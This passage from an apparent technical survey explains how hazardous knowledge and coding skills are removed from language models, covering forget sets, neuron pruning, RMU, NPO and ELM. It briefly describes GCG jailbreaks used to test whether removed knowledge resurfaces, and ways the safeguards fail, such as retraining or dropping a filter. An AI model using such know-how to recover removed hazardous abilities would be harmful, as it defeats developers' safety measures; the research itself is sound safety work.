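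They also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts but did not use them. RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training the model to preserve text close to the forget set tended to restore what it had just lost. With this retain set, Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

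The MMLU average hides losses in subjects close to the removed ones. The model kept its college biology and college computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and basic computer security, although nobody had decided to remove introductory virology. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to Wikitext, which doesn't mark the boundary between what RMU should remove and what it should keep. They released the unused retain sets in the hope that later methods could use them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the WMDP texts with Wikitext.

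A developer who defines the domain broadly can limit what legitimate users lose by keeping two versions of the model. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned version and giving approved virologists and security professionals access to the original. The developer would then have to verify who those people are and what they intend to do.

### Five forget sets for the same domain

The choice of texts can matter as much as the unlearning method. Xu and colleagues ran RMU on Llama 3 8B with five different forget sets for biology and cybersecurity. These included the official WMDP collection and three sets from earlier work: a textbook written by another language model, a keyword-based set and a filter-based set.

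The fifth forget set comes from their own method, BiForget, which has the target model write the set itself. The model lists topics in the domain and writes passages and questions about each, and BiForget keeps those that $\phi$ places in the domain. BiForget then uses jailbreaks to draw out material that ordinary prompts miss, and adds questions and answers that the model has probably memorised, judging by the high probability it gives them. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

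| Forget set used with RMU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Official WMDP texts | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| Textbook by another model | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| Keyword-based | 70.4 | 38.2 | 62.1 |
| Filter-based | 55.8 | 46.9 | 49.4 |
| BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |

Unlearning with the keyword-based set left the model's knowledge of biology almost intact. The filter-based set was worse in a way, since it lowered the model's MMLU score by 14 points and still left most of that knowledge in place. Anyone who had tried only one of these sets could easily have blamed RMU rather than the data.

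BiForget looks best here, but not in every test. With ELM, another unlearning method, it lowered MMLU to 57.3%, compared with 61.6% for the official texts. It also removed less cybersecurity knowledge than the official texts with all three methods that Xu and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which makes the examples it writes worse. This is a limitation because a model may know enough about a subject to be dangerous but too little to write a good forget set.

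### Dangerous abilities from harmless texts

Even a good forget set could leave the model with enough knowledge to recover the ability. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost one route for synthesising a chemical and finds another using its remaining knowledge of chemistry. A model might also rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Removing every text that could contribute would mean removing ordinary chemistry or programming.

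Barez and colleagues therefore expect developers to define the target over several rounds. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where designers often have to revise a reward after an agent finds an unexpected way to exploit it. A forget set would similarly grow as testers found new ways for the harmful ability to appear.

How far it would have to grow depends on how closely the dangerous knowledge is connected to the rest of its subject, which readers debated in the comments under Casper's 2023 post. One reader suggested practising on fictional worlds such as Harry Potter or Pokémon, which have their own facts and rules. Little else in the training data depends on them, whereas a great deal depends on physics. The reader thought bioweapons knowledge might also be a fairly small cluster that developers could separate from the rest of expert biology.

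Casper replied that the clear boundaries of fiction might be a drawback. He thought that unlearning to improve safety would probably involve subjects like biotechnology, and that a benchmark should show whether the model still knows mathematics and physics afterward. He proposed making a model unlearn each of several textbooks in turn and testing it on every subject after each one. The reader agreed about the testing but still thought that the harmful part was a small subset of biotechnology. The reader conceded that this depended on how much general knowledge is dual-use (useful for both good and harm).

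Another commenter thought that removing only the plainly dangerous documents could be worthwhile even if the model could reconstruct their contents. The model might have to write out its reasoning to do so, which would be easier to monitor.

Zephyr-7B's loss of virology knowledge under RMU may be evidence for Casper's view, but it isn't conclusive. Using Wikitext as the retain set did little to preserve virology, so the loss could reflect that choice more than any real entanglement.

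### Predicting the damage before removal

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) ran something close to Casper's grid on Wikipedia text. They grouped passages by meaning into 10 clusters, which served as domains, and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each of the 100 forget sets from a fresh copy of a model and tested the result on all the domains. They used three unlearning methods and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

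Su and colleagues measured damage mainly by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They reported results separately for the forget set, other passages from the same domain, and passages from the other nine domains. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, but only for Llama with gradient ascent (training that reverses the normal objective).

| Layer | Perplexity after removal, relative to before | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
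|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other domains | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The average damage fell with distance from the forget set for every model and method, but the boundary of the domain made little difference. The model lost 3.6 points on questions within the domain and 2.9 points on questions outside it.

These figures make the separable cluster look less likely, but gradient ascent is a crude method that does nothing to protect the retain set. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did less damage but also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%. Su and colleagues also discarded passages that fitted none of the 10 clusters. Those passages may well have included the borderline texts that make virology hard to mark out.

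They then tried to predict the damage without running the unlearning. Let $r_f$ be the factor by which unlearning multiplies the model's perplexity on the forget set, and $r_e$ the same factor for another set of texts. The quantity to predict is

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}.$$

A value of 0 means no damage to the other texts, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. The averages in the table give about 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for the others.

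The predictors use 80 features of the two sets, such as the length of the passages and how similar they are in meaning. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of predictor on nine domains and tested them on the tenth. The best predictor for each model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, but the worst of the three explained only 26% for gradient ascent on Qwen. The most informative single feature was the distance between the average meanings of the two sets. More distant sets were damaged less.

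Su and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank forget sets by risk, so that a developer knows which to test first and where to add retain data. It is hard to tell how accurate the rankings are. For UNDIAL, they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another. They also didn't test RMU or any hazardous subject. The method takes little enough compute to be worth trying as a first check, but it can't replace testing the edited model.

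### A narrow and a wide boundary for Harry Potter

A developer who wants a model to forget Harry Potter could define the domain narrowly, as the text of the novels, or broadly, as anything that mentions their characters, places or creatures.

| Text | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter of one of the novels | Forget | Forget |
| A fan's summary of the plot | Keep | Forget |
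| A newspaper profile of J. K. Rowling | Keep | Forget |
| An encyclopedia entry on the phoenix in Greek myth | Keep | Forget |
| A history of King's Cross station | Keep | Forget |

The model can still learn the plot from the summary if the boundary is narrow, but it may lose some Greek mythology and some of the history of London's railways if the boundary is wide.

MUSE, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used for this domain, uses the narrow boundary. It puts the novels in the forget set and pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki in the retain set. A reference model trained without the novels still scored 28.9 on questions about them, perhaps partly because of the wiki. It scored 74.5 on the retain set.

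Unlearning methods didn't follow this boundary. The model scored 14.8 on the novels and only 20.7 on the retain set after gradient ascent on BiForget's forget set, with a penalty for changing its other predictions. It had lost most of what it should have kept, as if the developer had chosen a much wider boundary. With a textbook-style forget set, it scored 9.2 on the retain set. The passages in that forget set strayed further from the subject, but the set was also five times as long as BiForget's.

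The better boundary depends on why the developer wants to remove the novels. If she only wants to stop the model from reciting them, the narrow boundary is enough, and it doesn't matter that the model still knows who teaches potions. If she is rehearsing the removal of a dangerous subject, leaving that knowledge in place is a failure. She would then move the plot summary into the forget set and put material about phoenixes and King's Cross in the retain set, so she could test whether the model still knew it.

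## Removing the ability to code by pruning neurons

Once a developer has a forget set and a retain set, the most direct way to remove an ability is to find the neurons it depends on and delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried this on the ability to write code. Their method, selective pruning, needs no list of facts and no further training. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill, has excellent datasets, and carries little risk in a research setting.

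### How selective pruning chooses neurons

Their forget set was code in many programming languages from GitHub. Their retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, after they had filtered out most of the code in it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on samples of both datasets and record the activations of every feed-forward neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots used 100,000 next-token predictions.
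2. Compute how important each neuron is to each dataset.
3. Divide its importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set.
4. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their input weights, output weights and biases to zero.
5. Run the pruned model on both datasets again, recompute the scores, and repeat.

The measure of importance that worked most reliably was the mean absolute activation. For a neuron $u$ with activation $n_u(d)$ on each item $d$ of a dataset $D$,

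$$I_{\text{abs}}(D,u) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}|n_u(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(u) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},u)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},u)+\epsilon}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when a neuron is inactive on the retain set. The other three measures were the share of activations above zero, the root mean square and the standard deviation. All four assume that a neuron's activation is usually close to zero and that departures from zero carry information.

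An invented example with three neurons shows how the score works. It ignores $\epsilon$.

| Neuron | Mean activation on code | Mean activation on text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The procedure deletes neuron A first, because this removes 51% of the three neurons' total activity on code and only 7% of their activity on text. Neuron B contributes almost as much to code, but deleting it would remove 57% of the activity on text. If the procedure continues, it will delete B next, so the developer has to decide when to stop. She could limit how much accuracy the model may lose on the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots continued deleting neurons until no feed-forward neurons were left, because they wanted to see the whole trade-off.

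But a neuron's activity is only a rough guide to what it does. The score doesn't account for the neuron's output vector, so a neuron that writes a large vector into the residual stream can score the same as one that writes a tiny vector. It also doesn't account for how later layers use that output.

Other neurons can take over the work of deleted ones, and recomputing the scores after each deletion partly deals with this problem. When Pochinkov and Schoots instead ranked all the neurons once and deleted them in that order, the results were about as good at first, but late in the process accuracy on code sometimes rose as they deleted more neurons.

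### What it cost to remove code

The largest OPT model tested, Meta's OPT-6.7B, lost about 80% of its accuracy on code and about 20% of its accuracy on general text. When pruning stopped at a 5% loss on text, the model lost only about 35% of its accuracy on code. Neither result is a clean removal, but in both the model lost far more accuracy on code than on text. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

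When Pochinkov first described these experiments in 2023, he summarised the whole trade-off in one number. Let $c$ be the share of its original accuracy on code that the model still has, and $t(c)$ the share it still has on text at that point. As pruning proceeds, the model moves along a curve from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The separability area is the area under this curve, scaled so that a straight diagonal gives 1:

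$$A = 2\int_0^1 t(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{separability} = 100 \times |1 - A|\ \%.$$

The separability would be 100% ($A$ = 2) if the model lost all its coding ability before it lost any accuracy on text, and 0% if it lost both at the same rate. Joining the two results for OPT-6.7B to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of about 1.63, or a separability of about 63%.

Pochinkov's own estimates for code and text were roughly 65–75% in larger models and 45–65% in smaller ones. He warned that the measure depends on the pruning method as well as the model. The measure also gives weight to the part of the curve where the model has lost most of its abilities and is no longer useful.

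Python was much harder to separate from other code. The 2023 estimates were 20–35% for larger models and 0–20% for smaller ones, where selective pruning did little better than deleting neurons at random. One would expect this if programming languages share most of the concepts a programmer needs, such as loops and functions. But some of the difficulty may come from the data, because the retain set was a code collection that included the Python files.

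Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned attention neurons, which are the numbers a head computes before its output matrix maps them back to the residual stream. They compared the two kinds of neuron by the largest difference they could achieve between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop in accuracy on text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
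| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

The advantage of feed-forward neurons disappears in Pythia, the only one of these models trained without dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though they had expected it to spread each ability over more neurons. The comparison covers only four models, which also differ in their training data, so it can't show whether dropout is responsible.

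Deleting whole attention heads worked even worse for code. It may work better for other abilities, since *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports four capabilities that depend strongly on a few heads. Removing the five most relevant heads badly damaged the target capability and left others largely intact, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

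### Whether abilities sit in separate neurons

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, extended the experiment to 19 collections of text. For each collection, they deleted feed-forward neurons from Mistral 7B until its accuracy on that collection fell by about 20%, then tested it on all the others. On average, this took 3.4% of the neurons. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of the original accuracy.

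| Collection removed | Code | Stack Exchange | PubMed Central | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 86 | 94 | 98 |
| Stack Exchange | 76 | 77 | 93 | 96 |
| PubMed Central | 96 | 95 | 79 | 96 |

Most of the damage was to related subjects. Removing the biomedical papers in PubMed Central cut the model's score on MMLU's professional medicine questions to 65% of its earlier value. Removing Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, hurt performance on code slightly more than removing code did, but removing code hurt performance on Stack Exchange less.

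Some results in the grid are hard to explain. Removing a collection of philosophy papers left the model with only 44% of its accuracy on European Parliament proceedings, while removing the proceedings themselves left it with 78%. Removing code raised the abstract algebra score to 118% of its earlier value, which may just be noise.

A comparison with an untrained network makes the neuron rankings harder to interpret. Pochinkov and colleagues ranked the neurons of a copy of Mistral with random weights in the same way. Subjects that shared more neurons in this copy also tended to share more in the trained model, although the copy had no abilities. Some of the apparent specialisation must therefore come from differences between the texts, such as their vocabulary. Training did change the pattern, and similar subjects, such as the two PubMed collections, kept or increased their overlap.

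Later work gives stronger evidence that broad abilities are partly separate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations for 46 tasks in six models. Removing the neurons most selective for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on non-language tasks by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors, while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Within each domain, the neurons used for different tasks overlapped heavily, and code belonged to the same domain as arithmetic and logic.

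Because of that grouping, it is easier to remove code while keeping general text than while keeping mathematics. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) used selective pruning as a baseline on newer models. It removed school mathematics while keeping Python, but it failed completely at removing Python while keeping mathematics, and the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. In Llama 3 8B, one of the four models compared, that would be about 46 of 458,752 neurons.

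Li, Sun and Weng think the likely cause is that coding and mathematics share neurons. They had found neurons in a small Gemma model that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. Shared neurons would explain why a model that loses coding also loses arithmetic, but they less easily explain why it stops producing sensible text. Pochinkov and Schoots had seen a similar breakdown while removing toxic comments from Llama 2 7B. The model's MMLU score fell to zero after two steps that each deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward and attention neurons. They suspected they had deleted a few critical neurons with very large activations, which affect how the network rescales its residual stream. If so, developers should check for such neurons before deleting any, whatever their scores.

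Excluding neurons that matter to many tasks seems to help. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) reports that some neurons influenced all seven of the tasks it covers, and that task-specific neurons remained after these were excluded. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), the neurons left after a similar exclusion mainly affected their own task. Neuron B in the invented example would be a candidate for exclusion, which would preserve its contribution to text but also to code.

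### Suppressing a skill without deleting neurons

Since many neurons serve several skills, Li, Sun and Weng leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, works on the number $v$ that a neuron receives before the nonlinear function $g$. For selected neurons, it estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this number on the forget set and on the retain set, treating both distributions as normal. If a new value fits the forget distribution better, the method will probably replace it with

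$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

where $f$ stands for forget and $r$ for retain. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A value of 3 then becomes −1, which is ordinary for mathematics and wrong for code. The chance of replacement rises with how much better the value fits the forget distribution.

Key Space Detection uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer together. It records these activations on the forget set and defines a box that extends a chosen number of standard deviations from their mean in every dimension. If the activations for a new prompt fall inside the box, the system stops and returns a message that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box of the right size contained the activations for every mathematics question in the sample and for none of the coding questions.

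With boxes for both skills, Llama 3 70B's score on MBPP, which tests Python programming, fell from 61.1% to 0.5%. Its score on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, fell from 47.5% to 8.1%, while its MMLU score hardly changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. No pruning result comes close to this. But the method attaches a filter to an intact model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. A coding request that looks unlike the sample may also fall outside the box. Li, Sun and Weng guarantee that requests outside the box are unaffected, which protects harmless questions but also means the model can still answer any coding requests the box misses.

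### What a fall in next-token accuracy shows

The accuracy figures for OPT and for the collections of text in the Mistral grid show how often a model predicts the next token correctly. This is a weak measure of programming ability because much of a program is easy to predict. The most common tokens in Python files include spaces, line breaks and brackets. Before pruning, OPT-1.3B predicted 70% of code tokens correctly, compared with 51% for general text, even though it was poor at programming. Pochinkov and Schoots partly corrected for the easy tokens by also reporting accuracy without the 50 most common ones. On that measure, pruning looked slightly more selective.

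Token accuracy can also understate the damage. If a program needs 100 correct tokens and a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will write the whole program correctly less than 1% of the time. Real programs can be written in more than one way, but a modest loss of accuracy could still make a model useless for programming.

For someone removing a dangerous skill, the opposite error is worse, which is to conclude that the skill is gone when it remains. A pruned model might predict GitHub files badly because it no longer knows their layout and conventions, but still know how to sort a list and explain the method in English. Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle text in the usual format of code. The Mistral grid is weak evidence that some knowledge survives. When accuracy on code had fallen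 to 78% of its original value, the score on high school computer science questions had fallen only to 92%.

A more direct test is to ask for programs and run them. *Reveal and Release* (2025), which removes coding ability by further training, measures the share of problems that the model's first program solves. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with 35 times as many test cases, that share fell to zero, while the model could still solve school mathematics problems. Under this test, a model gets no credit just for placing brackets correctly. But a score near zero doesn't show that the skill has been removed from the weights, since Key Space Detection lowered Llama 3 70B's score to 0.5% without changing any of them.

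### Recovery after pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots thought that pruning was more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They didn't test this by retraining their models, which they considered too expensive, so their results don't show whether the ability to code would have come back.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did retrain pruned models, but they wanted to make specialised models smaller, so they had deleted the neurons least specific to the task. They scored each neuron by the difference between its mean activation on code and on unrelated tasks, divided by its standard deviation, and removed those with the lowest scores. They then fine-tuned the models on about 7,000 coding examples. The table shows the percentage of problems that two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved on HumanEval, which tests a model's programs by running them.

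| Neurons removed | 7B, pruned | 7B, fine-tuned | 1.5B, pruned | 1.5B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | – | 62.8 | – |
| 20% | 65.9 | 78.1 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| 35% | 43.3 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning restored about 60% of what the larger model had lost at the heaviest pruning. A model can evidently regain much of its ability to program after losing a third of its feed-forward neurons, provided the neurons most specific to code remain.

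Siam and colleagues also deleted neurons in the reverse order, which is closer to selective pruning. Removing about 10% of the neurons, starting with the most task-specific, destroyed the models' performance on their own task, while their answers in dialogue and general question answering stayed fairly close to the originals. This is better evidence for specialised neurons than next-token accuracy. However, they report no attempt to retrain these models, which would be the most important test of removal.

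Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, deleted the neurons that ranked highest for a concept and then retrained the models. They used small models they had fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, they deleted the half of the neurons most associated with place names. The model's F1 score, which combines how many names it finds with how many of its answers are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back up to 0.915.

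The concept had been concentrated in the last layers, but after retraining it was strongest in an earlier one. The neurons that came to represent it had usually responded to similar concepts already. For example, one neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began to respond to "Damascus". This fits the redundancy of these networks and suggests that deleting the best neurons for a skill leaves others that can learn it quickly.

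DistilBERT's quick recovery could have been mostly new learning, because restoring the task took two passes through the data and Lo and colleagues had needed only three passes through the same data to teach it in the first place. Their ranking also failed to find the most important neurons in another small model, DistilGPT2. Deleting the top-ranked half lowered its F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. A relearning test for coding ability would have to start from a model that had lost its highest-scoring neurons.

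## Removing a domain by further training

The methods that researchers use most on hazardous domains keep every neuron and train the finished model a little further, whereas selective pruning deletes neurons without any training. They train on a forget set and a retain set, with an objective that rewards forgetting the first. The methods differ mainly in how the model should respond to text from the forget set instead of showing its knowledge.

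### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text. Gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the forget set $D_f$. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(x)].$$

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient also grows as the model forgets. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1-p$, so it is 0.1 when the model is 90% sure of the token and 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.001. Text that the model has already forgotten therefore produces the largest gradients, and these change weights that the model also uses for grammar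 and every other subject. This probably explains why reversed training damaged GPT-J in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

A common fix, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. This protects whatever the retain set covers, but the forgetting term is still unbounded.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) bounds it. The method comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and it treats the forget set as a collection of worse answers with no better ones beside them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

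$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. As $\pi_\theta(x)$ falls, the logistic function approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, which it cannot pass. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO takes the gradient of gradient ascent for each text and multiplies it by

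$$w(x) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^\beta}.$$

At the start, $w$ is 1 and the two methods are the same. For a passage of 100 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ falls to about 0.002 once the model has halved the probability of every token, and the passage then has almost no further effect on the weights.

NPO is gentler for this reason, but it can also stop early, which is consistent with how little it removed in Su and colleagues' experiments. Both losses specify only that certain texts should become improbable, not how the model should respond to a question about virology.

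### RMU: sending hazardous text to a random state

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the WMDP questions. RMU trains on the model's internal states, not its predictions. It is meant to make every token of hazardous text produce roughly the same meaningless state partway through the network, so that later layers receive no useful information.

Before training starts, RMU draws a vector whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales it to length 1. This vector $u$ then stays fixed. Let $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the state at token $t$ after layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ the same state in a frozen copy of the original. The two losses are

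$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u\|^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\|M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\|^2\right],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text and $D_r$ is the retain set. RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The constant $c$ sets the length of the random target, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts.

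In two dimensions, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. A hazardous token with the state $(1, 0)$ has a forget loss of $25 + 64 = 89$, and one with the state $(0, 1)$ has a forget loss of $36 + 49 = 85$. Training moves both states towards $(6, 8)$, where later layers can't distinguish them. If a harmless token's state drifts from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1)$ in the process, its retain loss is 0.01. With $\alpha = 1{,}200$, even this small drift adds 12 to the total loss.

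Li and colleagues found that they could compute the losses at a single layer $\ell$ and update the weights of only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. To remove two domains, RMU alternates between updating the weights on biology and on cybersecurity. The target also has to be long, because their experiments suggested that lengthening the states in early layers makes it difficult for later layers to process them.

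They tested RMU on three open models in 2024. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
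| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

No other method came close at the time. Li and colleagues ran three older methods on Zephyr-7B, and SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge of the three. It still left the model with 43.8% accuracy on the biology questions, and it lowered MMLU to 51.2% and MT-Bench to 1.43, a score at which a model can hardly hold a conversation.

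Two other tests checked for signs that RMU had only hidden the knowledge. In the first, simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The second used GCG, an automated jailbreak that uses gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the prompt. GCG broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test used one prompt from each domain.

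The jailbreak may have failed for a less reassuring reason. Dang, Pham and colleagues point out in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that once every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same state, changing a character in the prompt hardly affects the later layers, and the gradient that GCG follows is close to zero. The attack would then fail whether or not those layers still held the knowledge. RMU cannot remove knowledge from them, because it changes only three of the 32 layers in a network like Zephyr's. A LessWrong post comparing Zephyr-7B before and after RMU reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

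### Adaptive RMU

RMU depends heavily on which layer it is applied to. Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied the method to each layer of Zephyr-7B from the third to the last. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 on. The states of a transformer get longer with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. In the early layers, the states for hazardous text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards the target. In the later layers, the states were already longer than 6.5 and did not change, and the forget loss never converged.

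A larger $c$ removes more, but it also lowers MMLU. Adaptive RMU sets the length of the target separately for each text, as a multiple of the length that its state had in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\|h_{\text{new}}(x) - \beta\,\|h_{\text{old}}(x)\|\,u\|^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average state over the tokens of $x$, and $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ in NPO, is the multiple. Dang and colleagues still had to find its value, 5, by trial, but they no longer needed a separate search for every layer. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, the adaptive version lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity.

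At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works, the gain is harder to value.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Guessing scores 25%, so ordinary RMU left less than 4 points to remove in either domain. Adaptive RMU removed them, but the loss on MMLU rose from 1.3 points to 3.1. Adaptive RMU is most useful to someone who doesn't know which layer to choose.

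RMU is still the usual baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes a method that projects the changes away from directions the retained knowledge depends on. The paper reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi-34B, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### ELM: the model as its own classifier

An RMU model often answers questions about the removed domain with strings of symbols. This is unpleasant for a student with a harmless question, and it shows an attacker which subjects the developer removed. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) therefore started with the output they wanted, which is text that the original model would classify as written by someone ignorant of the subject. They call the method Erasure of Language Memory (ELM).

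A language model can act as a classifier because the start of a document changes how probable the rest is. A paragraph on viral genetics is more probable after "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after a sentence that introduces a novice. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities shows how strongly the model associates the paragraph with one author over the other. With $c_-$ for the expert's introduction and $c_+$ for the novice's, ELM trains the edited model towards

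$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Every probability on the right comes from the original model. Suppose that only three words can follow "The virus enters the cell through a":

| Next word | Original | Novice | Expert | Target, $\eta = 1$ |
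|---|---|---|---|---|
| receptor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| hole | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| door | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The expert's word becomes unlikely and the novice's favourite becomes the most likely. Gandikota and colleagues set the exponent $\eta$ to 500, which gives practically all the probability in the example to "hole", the word with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability. This probably helps explain why, as they report, the edited models write fluent text that doesn't always make sense. They suspect the change may be too aggressive in some cases.

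The training loss has one term that matches this target on the forget set and another that matches the original model's predictions on the retain set. Smaller models need a third term to keep their text fluent. For this term, ELM starts with a remark that the concept is harmful and the conversation should move on, generates a continuation from the modified distribution, and trains the model to produce it. Small ELM models therefore learn some deflection along with the forgetting. When asked about the genomes of two virus families, one produced a vague remark about alpha dominance, then a statement that the topic was too dangerous to pursue. Deflection alone would leave the answers readable inside the network. But after ELM, classifiers trained to recover them from the activations of Zephyr-7B did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to deflect.

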